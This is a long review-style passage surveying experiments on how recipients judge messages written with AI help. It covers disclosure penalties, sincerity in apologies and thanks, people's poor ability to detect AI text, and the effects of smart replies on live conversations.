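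Other research supports this distinction between the text and its sender. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rae in which an AI label did not change trust in the quality of a text, but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. Advertising is an exception to the usual pattern, since disclosure there has had both positive and negative effects.

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, November 2026) examined AI use without disclosure. The researchers took six real posts from before 2020 and had two language models refine them, each with four different prompts. Each of the 214 participants rated one original and three altered posts, all unlabelled. The researchers had expected the clearer writing to increase trust, but the altered posts scored only 0.016 points higher on a five-point scale,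 with a margin of error from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.13.

Participants then judged whether a human had written each post without AI. They were right 49% of the time, wrong 38% and undecided in the rest. They recognised 43% of the AI-altered posts, but also suspected AI in 22% of the originals. Telling the model not to sound like AI didn't make its posts harder to recognise. Participants identified 45% of those posts as AI-altered, compared with 39% when the prompt only asked the model to refine the text.

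This result is consistent with the disclosure penalty, because nobody disclosed the use of AI. The machine-altered LinkedIn posts kept their trust when readers had no reason to think about machines, while human-written text in the Airbnb experiments lost trust when readers thought a machine had produced it. Both results suggest that trust depends on what readers believe about a text, whether or not the belief is right. LinkedIn participants who said they judged posts by whether the writing "sounded like AI" rated the altered posts lower, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.18).

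Readers also tend to assume that a human wrote the text, sometimes even after learning otherwise. Among those who misidentified the author of JT's AI-refined text, 92% said a human wrote it alone.

### Whether to disclose or hide

Suppose Maya has used AI to write to Tom and is wondering whether to tell him. Let D be the trust she loses if she discloses it, E the trust she loses if she hides it and someone exposes her, and p the probability of exposure. If she hides it, she loses pE on average. So if she cares only about Tom's trust, hiding it is the better choice whenever p is less than D/E.

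In the dismissal-letter experiment, disclosing AI use lowered trust from 2.81 to 2.38, so D = 0.43 points. This 15% fall is close to the 16% to 20% in the earlier experiments. The experiment is also the right comparison for Maya, because the letter without a disclosure did not mention AI. The participants who read JT's own text were told that he had used no AI, and they may have trusted him more than if they had been told nothing.

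Schilke and Reimann's finding on exposure means that E is larger than D, so D/E is below 1 and a sender who is certain to be found out should disclose. The values of E used here are invented. If exposure is twice as damaging as disclosure (E = 0.86), hiding is better for the sender when the chance of exposure is below 50%. If it is four times as damaging (E = 1.72), the limit is 25%. The LinkedIn study suggests that readers can rarely be sure from the text alone whether AI was used, although Tom might find out another way, such as by seeing the chatbot open on Maya's laptop. The incentive to hide AI use in a single message can therefore be strong.

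The risk of being found out grows over a long friendship. If each hidden use has an independent 5% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one is discovered over n messages is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50% at the fourteenth message. From then on, hiding is the worse choice if E is twice D and one disclosure at the start would have covered all the messages. E may also grow with time, because Tom would learn that Maya had misled him repeatedly, and his suspicion might spread to later messages.

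Hiding AI use can reduce trust even if nobody exposes the sender. In the Airbnb experiments, participants trusted hosts in mixed sets less if their profiles seemed machine-written, even though no profile was labeled. If suspicion alone lowers Tom's trust in Maya by S, which is smaller than D, she keeps more trust on average by hiding only when p is below (D − S)/(E − S). With D = 0.43, E = 0.86 and S equal to half of D, this limit falls from 50% to 33%.

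The calculation also leaves out honesty. Maya may not want to deceive Tom, and Tom has an interest in knowing whose words he is reading. If avoiding the deception is worth H points of trust to her, the original limit becomes (D − H)/E. If H is at least as large as D, she should disclose however unlikely exposure is. She can also avoid both losses by writing the message herself. All these estimates of D come from judgements of strangers, whereas Tom knows Maya well. He might forgive a disclosure more easily, but he might also take exposure harder.

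### Whether the penalty is shrinking

The penalty seems likely to shrink as AI use spreads. In the Airbnb experiments, distrust disappeared when readers believed that every host had used AI. Schilke and Reimann (2026) argue that once AI use seems routine, readers may no longer ask whether the sender is committed or authentic. Diamond suggested that AI may already have been common enough by 2024 to explain the lack of an effect on text messages.

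Other findings suggest that the penalty could last. People who use AI often still distrust others who disclose it. In the dismissal-letter experiment, Schilke and Reimann found almost no separate link between trust and how typical the director's methods seemed once they accounted for commitment and authenticity. Readers could therefore come to see AI use as normal and still dislike it when it looks like a lack of care. As long as some people use AI and others don't, readers also face the kind of mixture that produced the replicant effect.

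The published effects range from about a quarter of a standard deviation for labelled Airbnb profiles in 2019 to 0.46 for the dismissal letter and about 0.7 for JT's AI-refined social media post, both published in 2026. These results don't show a decline in the penalty, but the experiments used different tasks and compared different kinds of AI help, so the increase isn't evidence that it has grown either.

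To measure the trend, researchers would need to repeat the same experiment over several years, or run it in countries with different levels of AI use. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the disclosure experiments it reviews all used American, Dutch or British samples. None included Denmark, where AI use is already widespread.

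## Experiments on sincerity in apologies, thanks and comfort

An apology depends on sincerity more than a dismissal letter does, because people have little reason to forgive someone they think isn't sorry. AI help should therefore harm senders more in apologies, thank-you notes and condolences than in work emails or host profiles. Most of the evidence fits that expectation, and some of it helps to explain what readers object to.

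### Apologies between colleagues and help between friends

In *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, Glikson and Asscher (2023) ran three studies in which participants read about a conflict at work and the apology that followed. The AI tools included machine translation, so the person apologising could have had an innocent reason to use them. Participants still found the apology less genuine and were less willing to forgive when that person had chosen to use AI tools, and admitting it did not help.

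Using only one of the three available tools, however, did not make the apology seem less authentic. Glikson and Asscher suggest that limited help keeps the final wording close to what the person originally meant. Schilke and Reimann found a loss of trust even when AI had only proofread a text. The two results concern different judgements, since a reader can believe an apology and still think a little less of the person who needed help with it.

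The number of tools used is also a crude measure of help, since one tool can change a message more than three others combined. Participants may have given senders credit for restraint because they could see when someone had three tools and used only one. Outside the experiment, recipients rarely know what help a sender turned down.

An experiment by Liu, Kang and Wei on close friends suggested that getting help with a message from another person harms the friendship about as much as getting help from AI. The researchers had reasoned in *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* that people compare what each side puts into a relationship, so a friend who seems to put in less should leave them less satisfied and less certain about it. According to Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023), AI and human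 help also did not differ significantly in how much uncertainty they caused or how appropriate they seemed.

The appropriateness result is the most informative because an objection to AI itself should have affected it, but the experiment was small enough to miss a modest difference.

### Weaker evidence of warmth or dislike of AI

A reader who sees that John had AI help with his apology could conclude that John is cold, or that the apology is weak evidence of what he is like. Both conclusions would lower John's rating, so apologies alone can't show which one readers draw. Khadpe and colleagues therefore added messages that make the sender look bad. If readers hold AI use against John, he should seem even colder when he blames someone with AI help. If they only treat the message as weaker evidence about him, he should seem no colder than he would without AI help, and perhaps less cold.

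In the scenario, the participant and a friend called John belong to a community group. One of them organises a neighbourhood event with the other's help, and people at a meeting criticise the event harshly. John then sends a short text either taking the blame or putting it on the participant. GPT-4 wrote all the messages, but only half the participants saw a note saying that parts of the text "were written with the help of AI".

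In the first study, 119 people rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did (W) and how likely a cold person would be to do so (C). The researchers calculated W/(W + C). A score of 0.5 means the message does not help to tell warm people from cold ones, and a higher score suggests warmth. The apology scored 0.75 without the AI note and 0.50 with it. Blame scored 0.39 without the note and 0.50 with it, but that change could be due to chance.

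Suppose Tom thinks there is a 60% chance that John is warm. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, though they aren't true ones, an apology without the note raises Tom's estimate to (0.6 × 0.75)/(0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25), or 82%, and blame without the note lowers it to 49%. With the note, Tom's estimate stays at 60% after either message, so on average readers treated an apology with AI help as no evidence about John's warmth.

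The second study was preregistered and had 280 participants. In some versions, people praised the event, so that John could thank the participant or brag. Participants rated his warmth on eight traits, such as kind and trustworthy, and the table shows the average ratings out of 7.

| John's message | Without AI note | With AI note | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
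| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |

Warmth fell by about 0.9 standard deviations for thanks and 1.3 for apologies, more than trust fell in the earlier experiments with the dismissal letter and JT's social media post. The comparison is loose because warmth and trust are different measures, but one would expect larger losses for messages about feelings.

The pattern across the four messages is the main evidence against a general dislike of AI. Without the note, John seemed 1.63 points warmer when he thanked or apologised than when he bragged or blamed. With the note, the difference shrank to 0.49. A general dislike would have lowered all four ratings and left the difference about the same. The ratings for bragging and blaming were near the middle of the scale, so they had plenty of room to fall.

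That position near the middle also means that the brags and blame hardly made John seem cold, so there was little coldness for the AI note to weaken. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that AI help makes a blaming sender seem less cold, but neither of the two small rises was statistically significant. The margins of error also allow for a fall of about 0.3 points, so readers may mildly dislike AI use as well as treating the message as weaker evidence.

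The same ratings could also reflect a rule about when to use AI, if readers think it is out of place in an apology but acceptable in a boast. To distinguish this from the explanation that AI help weakens a message as evidence of the sender's feelings, researchers would need to test clearly hostile messages. If AI help made an insult seem much less cold, a rule against using AI in apologies could not explain the change.

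University of Michigan researchers found that people were more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than of negative ones, according to *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, 2026). The most likely reason is that a false apology can win forgiveness, while few people gain anything by pretending to be angry.

AI help may protect a sender from blame when a conversation goes wrong. Hohenstein and Jung, cited by Khadpe and colleagues, found that recipients who knew about the AI held the sender less responsible for a bad outcome. They compared this effect to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash.

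In the second study, the AI note did make John seem less competent, whichever message he sent. His competence was rated 4.09 out of 7 with the note and 4.70 without it. The reasons participants gave for his AI use suggest why. Of the 145 reasons the researchers counted, 73 were that John needed help finding the right words, which is a much milder judgement than that he was insincere. Another 30 mentioned the sensitive topic, 22 a lack of time and 11 laziness. Only 9 reflected a belief that he didn't care about the person he was writing to.

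### Love letters, recipes and computer code

In six British experiments, Claessens, Veitch and Everett compared using AI for personal messages with using it for practical tasks. According to the University of Kent, people who used AI for personal messages seemed less authentic, less trustworthy and less caring. People who used it for tasks such as computer code or daily schedules drew far less criticism.

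This contrast suggests that saved effort alone can't fully explain why people think worse of someone for using AI. Few people would think worse of someone for having a chatbot write a dinner recipe, though that saves effort too. According to the abstract of the final paper, held by the University of Kent, reduced effort did not consistently harm impressions of character across all tasks, and it did the most harm in tasks that maintain relationships.

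Participants also thought less of the work itself. Collins, in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, notes that people who used AI for personal messages made a poor impression even when the text was of high quality. In Rae's experiment, by contrast, an AI label hurt the creator's reputation but not trust in the quality of the text. It is easier for readers to judge a useful report separately from its author than to judge a love letter separately from its sender.

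An earlier version of the University of Kent paper also examines whether it matters if people use AI as a tool or hand it the whole task, and if they acknowledge using it. People who used AI for personal messages made a worse impression even when they finished the task themselves, gave good reasons for the help and were honest about it.

Glikson and Asscher found, more encouragingly, that limited help did not harm an apology. The two results are compatible if finishing a letter that AI began leaves more AI wording in the text than using one tool out of three does. The British experiments also averaged about 650 participants each, enough to detect quite small losses.

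Evidence from informational texts gives only weak support to the contrast between personal and practical writing. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German online experiment in which an AI label on a short text about nutrition made little difference to the text's ratings. Only about 42% of those who read the labelled version reported that it had mentioned a source, so many participants may have missed the label. AI use is harder to miss when a researcher describes a friend who used ChatGPT for an apology.

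### Comfort from a friend, a florist or ChatGPT

In *The illusion of empathy*, Dorigoni and Giardino (2025) tested messages about the birth of a child and a diagnosis of terminal illness. They attributed the messages to a close friend, a florist, Google or ChatGPT. In one experiment participants rated each message before and after learning its source, and in the other they knew the source from the start. Participants valued messages less when the source was artificial or emotionally distant. Ratings of authenticity and moral respect, meaning how far a message seems to recognise a person's dignity, fell most when the source was ChatGPT.

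The steeper fall for ChatGPT than for the florist suggests that readers object to AI itself as well as to borrowed words, since a florist's verse isn't the sender's own wording either. This is contrary to what Liu, Kang and Wei found for close friends.

However, crediting a message to ChatGPT instead of a friend changes who wrote the words and also removes the friend from the exchange. When Maya sends Tom a text that ChatGPT drafted, she is still the one who remembered his father and decided to write. Research by Liu, Mittal and colleagues, which Khadpe and colleagues cite, comes closer to this case. It found that people who sent condolences or invitations seemed less warm when they appeared to have had AI help.

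Studies of online emotional support allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can keep a reply's wording the same and change only who it is attributed to. Lee's (2026) Korean essay on AI-written apologies, *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, describes nine such experiments at the Hebrew University with more than 6,000 participants. Participants found the same reply more authentic when it was labelled as written by a human.

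*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) appears to describe the same research. AI had written every reply, but some were labelled as human, and the researchers asked participants how much they thought AI had edited those. The more editing participants suspected, the less empathetic they found the reply. A human name therefore doesn't fully protect senders like Maya if the reader suspects they had help. But the link could also run the other way, since participants may have suspected AI editing because a reply seemed unempathetic.

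### When suspicion spreads to the next message

Cao and Li avoided part of that problem by trying to create suspicion themselves. Their paper, *The sequential replicant effect in interpersonal sincerity*, appeared in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in October 2026. Lee reports that they ran two preregistered experiments, mostly with Chinese students aged 18 to 24. In the first, 546 people played an instructor who receives an apology from a student. In the second, 561 played a teacher who receives a thank-you letter. The message carried a clear sign of AI involvement, an ambiguous sign or none.

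Even an ambiguous sign of AI made the message seem less sincere, and a clear sign had a larger effect. A sender can therefore seem less sincere without disclosing any use of AI. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.138 for the apology and 0.089 for the thanks, both between the medium and large benchmarks that Sahebi and colleagues use.

Participants then read another message with no sign of AI. Before the experiment, some of them had watched a 90-second video about AI use in everyday conversation. Those who had seen the video were more suspicious of the second message, which made it seem less sincere to them. In the second experiment, suspicion also made participants less willing to show gratitude in return.

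Cao and Li call this the sequential replicant effect, after the distrust found in the Airbnb experiments. A short video reminding participants that people use AI in conversation made them doubt a later message that gave them no reason to. If this happens outside experiments, AI use also creates some distrust of people who write every word themselves. News stories and advertisements for writing assistants might have the same effect as the video.

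It is uncertain how widely this finding applies. The video probably caused the extra suspicion, but it is less clear that suspicion made the messages seem less sincere, because readers who were unmoved by a message may have become suspicious of it for that reason. Participants who watched a video about AI and then judged the sincerity of messages also had a strong hint about what the researchers expected. Teachers have particular reasons to wonder whether students used AI, so suspicion may spread more easily in these scenarios than between friends. Participants saw all the messages in one sitting, so the experiment cannot show whether the suspicion would last until the next day.

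### Low effort, dishonesty and borrowed words

Dishonesty is the easiest of the three explanations to test. If readers objected only to deception, they should judge a sender who admitted using AI no worse. Yet Glikson and Asscher found that admitting it did not make an apology more convincing, and the British participants gave lower ratings to people who were honest about using AI in personal messages. Maya may feel less guilty after telling Tom, but he can still be disappointed. Deception matters more as something that adds to this basic loss, and it can explain why Schilke and Reimann found that being exposed by a third party does more damage than disclosing AI use oneself.

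Low effort explains more of the results. It fits the similar ratings for AI and human help in the experiment on close friends, because both spare the sender work. It also fits the harsh judgements of AI-written love letters, if readers treat effort as a sign of caring rather than a virtue in itself. But John's readers seldom called him lazy or short of time. They mostly imagined someone struggling to find words, and the warmth ratings of his apologies still fell by more than a point.

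Ratings of effort are also an imperfect measure of how long someone worked. In experiments by Wenger and colleagues, participants could choose whether a human or an AI would respond to an upsetting situation. They chose humans more often, but when they did choose the AI, they rated its responses as more effortful. They knew a machine had written those responses, so they were probably judging how elaborate the text looked. A long, detailed AI letter might therefore look effortful even to a reader who knows its sender did little work.

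The idea that readers want the sender's own words better explains the results for John's apologies. If John had to rely on a machine to express his regret, the wording shows less about how he feels, even if he spent an hour on the message. The idea also fits Glikson and Asscher's finding that limited AI help did no harm.

People disagree about whether a sincere message has to be in the sender's own words. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), a study of online posts about AI in romantic messages, found that many users judged sincerity by the feeling behind a message rather than its phrasing. On that view, a sender can adopt a sentence and mean it, as people do with greeting cards. Others thought that finding the words was part of being sincere. One Reddit user described a man who sent AI-written love notes and "let you believe the words were his own". Some partners who learned about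 the AI's help took it as proof that the sender wanted to get the message right, while others felt betrayed.

Effort and ownership are hard to separate because when AI writes more of a message, the sender usually does less work and fewer of the words are hers. In the British researchers' account, low effort makes the result seem less authentically the person's own.

An experiment could test the effects of effort and authorship separately by comparing two apologies from Maya to Tom. In one, she spends an hour rejecting chatbot drafts until one says what she means. In the other, she types a clumsy apology of her own in a minute. Tom should prefer the first if he cares about effort and the second if he wants her own words. Until researchers run such a test, the best reading is that both matter because both help a reader judge what the sender feels. The penalty can occur without dishonesty, and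 a general dislike of AI doesn't explain the results for brags and blame well.

### Invented senders and real friends

The loss of sincerity appeared among American, British and Chinese participants, so it probably isn't limited to one country. But most of these participants, like the readers of JT's text, judged invented senders, and repeating similar scenarios in different places doesn't show what happens when a real friend apologises.

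If the weakened-evidence explanation is right, AI help should do less harm between people who know each other well. Suppose Tom is already 95% sure that Maya cares about him. With the scores from John's apology, an apology from her would raise this to 98% without an AI note and leave it at 95% with one, a difference of about 3 percentage points. If Tom were only 60% sure that someone cared, the difference would be 22 points, because he would be relying on the apology to find out.

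Friendship could also make the penalty larger. People expect more effort from a friend than from a stranger, so a friend who has a chatbot write the message may seem to break an understanding between them. Liu, Kang and Wei found lower satisfaction even though their participants imagined a close friend, which is evidence against the idea that closeness removes the problem. That evidence isn't conclusive, because the participants didn't have years of experience with the imagined friend, as Tom has with Maya.

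Khadpe and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether AI help changes how people behave towards the sender. Tom might rate Maya's apology as less warm but still accept it to keep the friendship.

Finally, using the same text in both conditions isolates the effect of the AI label but doesn't measure how AI changes what people write. GPT-4 wrote the apology in both cases, and it scored 5.83 for warmth without the label and 4.75 with it. Someone who writes badly might not have reached 5.83 alone. Their choice is between an openly AI-assisted apology and what they would have done without AI, which might be to send a clumsy message or nothing.

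## Experiments in which recipients are not told about AI

Senders rarely mention that AI helped with a message, so the recipient usually has only the text to judge by. In experiments that don't tell recipients about AI, they mostly give the sender full credit, rather than trusting every message a little less as signalling theory would predict. In one live experiment, hidden AI help even improved people's opinion of the person they were talking to.

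### Four emails from Alex

In November 2024, Zhu and Molnar asked 647 Americans to imagine getting an email of about 230 words from someone called Alex. Each participant read one of four emails: thanks from a close friend, an application to work as a nanny, a cover letter for a job as a data analyst, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all four, with minimal editing. The survey's title mentioned social perceptions but not AI, so participants had no particular reason to think about chatbots.

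The researchers then randomly chose what to tell each participant about the email. Some were told nothing and went straight on to judge Alex. The others read a short description of AI chatbots. The researchers told some of this second group that Alex had written the text alone, "word by word", and others that Alex had generated the whole message with a chatbot and changed nothing. They asked the rest to imagine being unsure which had happened.

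Participants rated Alex from 1 to 7 on ten traits, such as sincerity, politeness, intelligence and diligence. Zhu and Molnar converted the ratings to standard deviations above or below the average for that email, then averaged the ten traits.

| What participants knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it alone | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
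| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

The disclosure penalty here (d = 1.69) is more than three times as large as the penalty for the dismissal letter. This may be partly because Alex did no writing, whereas the managing director might have edited ChatGPT's draft.

Participants who were not told that AI had written Alex's email thought as well of Alex as those who believed that Alex had written every word. The margin of error allows for a drop of at most 0.08 in their opinion of Alex.

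Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 Americans and less formal messages, including a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the results were the same. This time, participants also estimated how much mental effort the sender had made. Uninformed readers assumed as much effort as readers who knew that a person had written the text, although nobody had made that effort.

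When the researchers disclosed the AI, participants gave lower ratings for mental effort and for how accurately the text reflected the sender's feelings, and these lower ratings accounted for the whole penalty. This supports the view that readers care about both effort and the sender's own words. But participants gave all these ratings in one questionnaire, so those who disliked the sender may have rated everything lower.

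Molnar reports in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* that people who used AI for their own messages were not more suspicious of other people's, even if they used it at least every other day. They did penalise disclosed AI use slightly less than people who rarely or never used it.

### How much AI use readers assume

Zhu and Molnar used the ratings to estimate how likely the unsure participants thought it was that a chatbot had written the email. They assumed that an unsure reader's impression, I_U, is a weighted average of two others:

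I_U = p_H × I_H + p_AI × I_AI

I_H is the impression of someone who certainly wrote the message, and I_AI the impression of someone who certainly generated it. The weights p_H and p_AI are the probabilities that the reader gives to each case, and they add up to one. Solving for p_AI gives:

p_AI = (I_U − I_H)/(I_AI − I_H) = (0.13 − 0.39)/(−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.19

Unsure participants therefore rated Alex as if there were about a 19% chance that a chatbot had written the email. The figure ranged from 14% for the cover letter to 24% for the nanny's application. When Zhu and Molnar instead measured how positive participants' own descriptions of Alex were, the figure was 14%.

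For uninformed participants, the formula gives an estimate just below zero, which corresponds to no suspicion, though the margin of error allows for suspicion of up to about 6%.

By contrast, 46% of participants had used a chatbot in the previous two weeks to write or edit a message to someone. Zhu and Molnar conclude that people's impressions of senders are too positive. However, the share of people who had used a chatbot at least once isn't directly comparable with the 19% chance that unsure participants gave to one email being AI-written. On average, participants had used AI for messages on 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16% of them, and on those days they may still have typed most of their messages themselves. Many will also have used it only for editing, whereas the experiment asked about an email that a chatbot might have written entirely. The true share of emails written entirely by a chatbot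 could well have been below 19%, in which case the unsure participants were too suspicious.

Comparing uninformed and unsure participants gives stronger evidence that readers overlook AI. Neither group knew who had written the email, but raising the possibility of AI lowered the average impression from 0.43 to 0.13. Readers who had already considered that possibility should have had little reason to change their minds. Some of the drop may have occurred because participants who read about chatbots and were then told that it was unclear who wrote the email took this as a hint that AI had written it. Either way, such a reminder can also harm honest senders, like the video in Cao and Li's experiments.

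Zhu and Molnar suggest two further reasons why even the unsure participants were generous. Wrongly accusing a friend of using AI may seem worse than wrongly trusting one, so readers may give the sender the benefit of the doubt. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance of AI might rate Alex as if the chance were 19%, so the formula would understate their suspicion. People may also prefer to believe that their friends write their own messages. Participants guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot for messages, but only 34% of the people close to them. Closeness made no clear difference to the ratings, though. The implied suspicion was 18% for the friend and 20% for the colleague, compared with 24% and 14% for the two strangers.

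### Mistaken ideas about what AI writing looks like

Most people are bad at recognising AI-written text, even when they consider that AI may have written it. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, tested 4,600 people on self-descriptions from job, dating and home-rental profiles, some written by people and the rest by language models. In the three main experiments, participants identified the author correctly between 50% and 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Paying them for correct answers didn't help, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

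Participants tended to agree with one another, so they weren't guessing at random. They shared ideas about AI writing that were often wrong. Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made people suspect AI with the features of AI-written profiles.

| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers called it AI-written | Odds that AI had written it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
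| Repetition | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical mistakes | 5% higher | 15% lower |
| Long words | Higher | Lower |
| Family topics or "I" and "my" | Lower | No clear difference |

Nonsense and repetition were useful clues that a profile was AI-written, and a simple rule based only on them would have been right 59% of the time. Participants lost this advantage by also relying on misleading clues. A sender can exploit such mistakes. When the researchers selected AI-written profiles with features that people associate with human writing, participants judged 66% of them to be human-written, compared with 52% of the profiles that people had actually written.

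These experiments used models from before ChatGPT, and the nonsense and repetition those models produced are no longer much help in spotting AI text. Detection was already getting harder before ChatGPT. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, a Japanese study, cites research in which readers' accuracy fell from 58% for texts by GPT-2 to 50% for texts by its successor, GPT-3. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish human writing from the work of any of six language models, including quite small ones that anyone can download.

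Some readers are much better at recognizing AI writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to judge whether magazine and news articles were written by AI and explain their answers. Four readers who seldom or never used language models for writing identified 57% of the AI-written articles but also labeled 52% of the human-written ones as AI. Five who often used them for writing identified 93% and mislabeled about 4% of the human-written ones. They knew which words the models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament", and that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does. The inexperienced readers were almost as confident as the experienced ones.

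Russell and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Molnar's finding that heavy AI users are no more suspicious than others, but Russell and colleagues asked people to look for AI, while Zhu and Molnar's uninformed participants had no reason to look. The skilled readers were also a selected group. The researchers found one person who was excellent at detecting AI and then recruited four people with similar experience. One of the five later caught only 17% of articles by a newer model, o1-pro, and none after the researchers had told the model to write more like a human. A short text to a friend also contains far fewer clues than an article.

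Feedback can help readers learn to recognize AI-written text under some conditions. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, each about 100 words long, and asked which one a person had written. Those who learned after each pair whether they were right became more accurate, and their confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. Without that feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt surest. Feedback may have helped here but not with the profiles because comparing two texts is easier than judging one. In ordinary life, the recipient of a message has no second version to compare it with and isn't told when a guess is wrong.

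Clues that help readers recognise AI writing in one kind of text can mislead them in another. First-person wording did not help readers identify which of the profiles were AI-written. In *A moral Turing test*, it did help people recognise AI-written moral arguments, as did length and typing errors, although they were only weakly able to do so.

Conversation doesn't make AI much easier to spot. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 786 people work on tasks by text chat in groups of three, in which some teammates were secretly AI. The experiment concerns only recognition, because the AI teammates didn't write on anyone's behalf. Participants identified 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the human ones. A computer program could tell the two apart with high accuracy from the way they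 wrote. Participants relied instead on cues such as quick replies, which had little to do with whether a teammate was human.

Suppose Tom thinks that AI wrote 20% of the messages he receives, and he suspects that it wrote one from Maya. If he judges messages as accurately as Yan and colleagues' participants did, the probability that he is right is (0.2 × 0.317)/(0.2 × 0.317 + 0.8 × 0.276), or 22%, barely above the initial 20%. With the error rates of Russell's experienced readers, it would be 85%.

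### Smart replies in live conversations

In the experiments described so far, the words stayed the same and only the reader's beliefs changed. In real life, an assistant also changes the words, which could make the sender more likeable. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, studied both effects in live text conversations.

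The researchers recruited 219 pairs of strangers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each pair had to agree on the three best ways for the site to deal with unfairly rejected work. A typical conversation had 21 messages and lasted just under seven minutes. Some participants could tap smart replies from Google's system, while others had to type everything. The researchers randomly assigned each person separately, so smart replies could be available to both members of a pair, only one, or neither.

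Hohenstein and colleagues used the random draw to isolate the effect of the smart replies themselves, a method economists call instrumental variable analysis. Simply comparing people who tapped many smart replies with people who tapped few would be misleading. Friendly people might tap more of them, for example, and their partners would like them for other reasons.

The draw strongly affected how many smart replies a person sent but was unrelated to the person's character. Partners didn't know its result or which messages were smart replies. So if people gave higher ratings to partners who could use smart replies, the most likely reason was the smart replies those partners sent. To estimate the effect of actual use, the researchers divided the difference in ratings by the difference in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that access raises the share of smart replies from zero to 20% of a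 person's messages, and their partner's rating of them by 0.3 points. The estimated effect is then 0.15 rating points for each additional 10 percentage points of smart replies.

This reasoning assumes that access to smart replies affects the partner only through the ones a person sends. It would fail if people read a cheerful suggestion, ignored it and typed something more cheerful than they otherwise would have. Hohenstein and colleagues found no significant change of this kind in the messages people typed themselves, though a small one remains possible.

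Smart replies made up 14% of all messages, close to the 12% that Google reported for Gmail in 2017. People with access to them sent about 10% more messages per minute. The more smart replies people used, the more cooperative their partners found them and the closer their partners felt to them, but using smart replies made no difference to how dominant they seemed.

After the conversation, participants also guessed how often their partner had used smart replies. In contrast to the results for actual use, the more smart replies people thought their partner had used, the less cooperative and more dominant they found the partner, and the less close they felt. This held after the researchers took the partner's actual use into account.

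Both results can be true because participants were poor at guessing whether their partners used smart replies. Their guesses had a correlation of only 0.22 with actual use, so they suspected many partners who had typed everything and missed many who had sent smart replies. When a smart reply such as "Sounds good!" went unnoticed, the partner probably just seemed friendly.

The random draw supports the conclusion that smart replies improved the ratings, but suspicion wasn't randomly assigned, so the evidence that it lowered them is weaker. Participants may have found a partner cold or unhelpful and then concluded that the partner was using smart replies. The Airbnb experiment in which people guessed the author of each profile had the same weakness.

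The benefit may also be limited to moderate use. Hohenstein and colleagues excluded six pairs who had mostly clicked smart replies instead of having a proper conversation. The smart replies were also short stock phrases, so the result doesn't show what happens when a chatbot writes a whole letter.

### Emotional tone and blame

Hohenstein and colleagues suspected that people liked partners who used smart replies because the replies were positive. In a second experiment, they gave 291 pairs Google's smart replies, only positive replies such as "I like it", only negative replies such as "I don't get it", or no suggestions. A program scored the emotional tone of each conversation from −1 to 1.

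Conversations were more negative with negative smart replies than with positive ones (d = 0.35) or Google's (d = 0.32). Google's replies had about the same effect as the positive ones, but conversations with Google's replies were not clearly more or less positive than conversations without smart replies. Whoever writes the suggestions can therefore shift the mood of a conversation between two other people.

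The shift came almost entirely from the ready-made sentences. When the researchers scored only what people had typed, the differences between the groups nearly vanished. This makes one result of the first experiment less certain, that people whose partners used more smart replies typed more positive messages themselves. If that effect were strong, it should have appeared in the second experiment too.

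The second experiment measured tone but not what people thought of each other, so it doesn't show that a positive tone caused the better ratings in the first experiment. Faster replies might also have contributed. Participants with smart replies in the second experiment knew that AI was supplying them, unlike the recipients in the first, who learned about smart replies only afterwards.

When a conversation goes badly, knowing that AI was involved can lead people to blame the sender less. In the crumple-zone experiment, people shifted some of the blame to the AI and, Hohenstein and colleagues add, trusted it more than their partner. If a smart reply sounds curt and Tom knows that Maya tapped it, he may blame the phone. If he thinks she typed it, he can only blame her. Maya therefore gets both the credit for kind AI suggestions and the blame for unkind ones when Tom doesn't know she used them.

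### Messages with money at stake

*Experimental Evidence for Efficiency Gains on Trust via AI-Mediated Communication* describes two online studies, with 1,637 participants, that used the trust game to test whether AI help changes what people do with real money. Before each game, some participants could write a message to persuade the other player to trust them, either alone or with an AI assistant. The researchers varied whether the other player learned about the AI, and whether the writer expected this.

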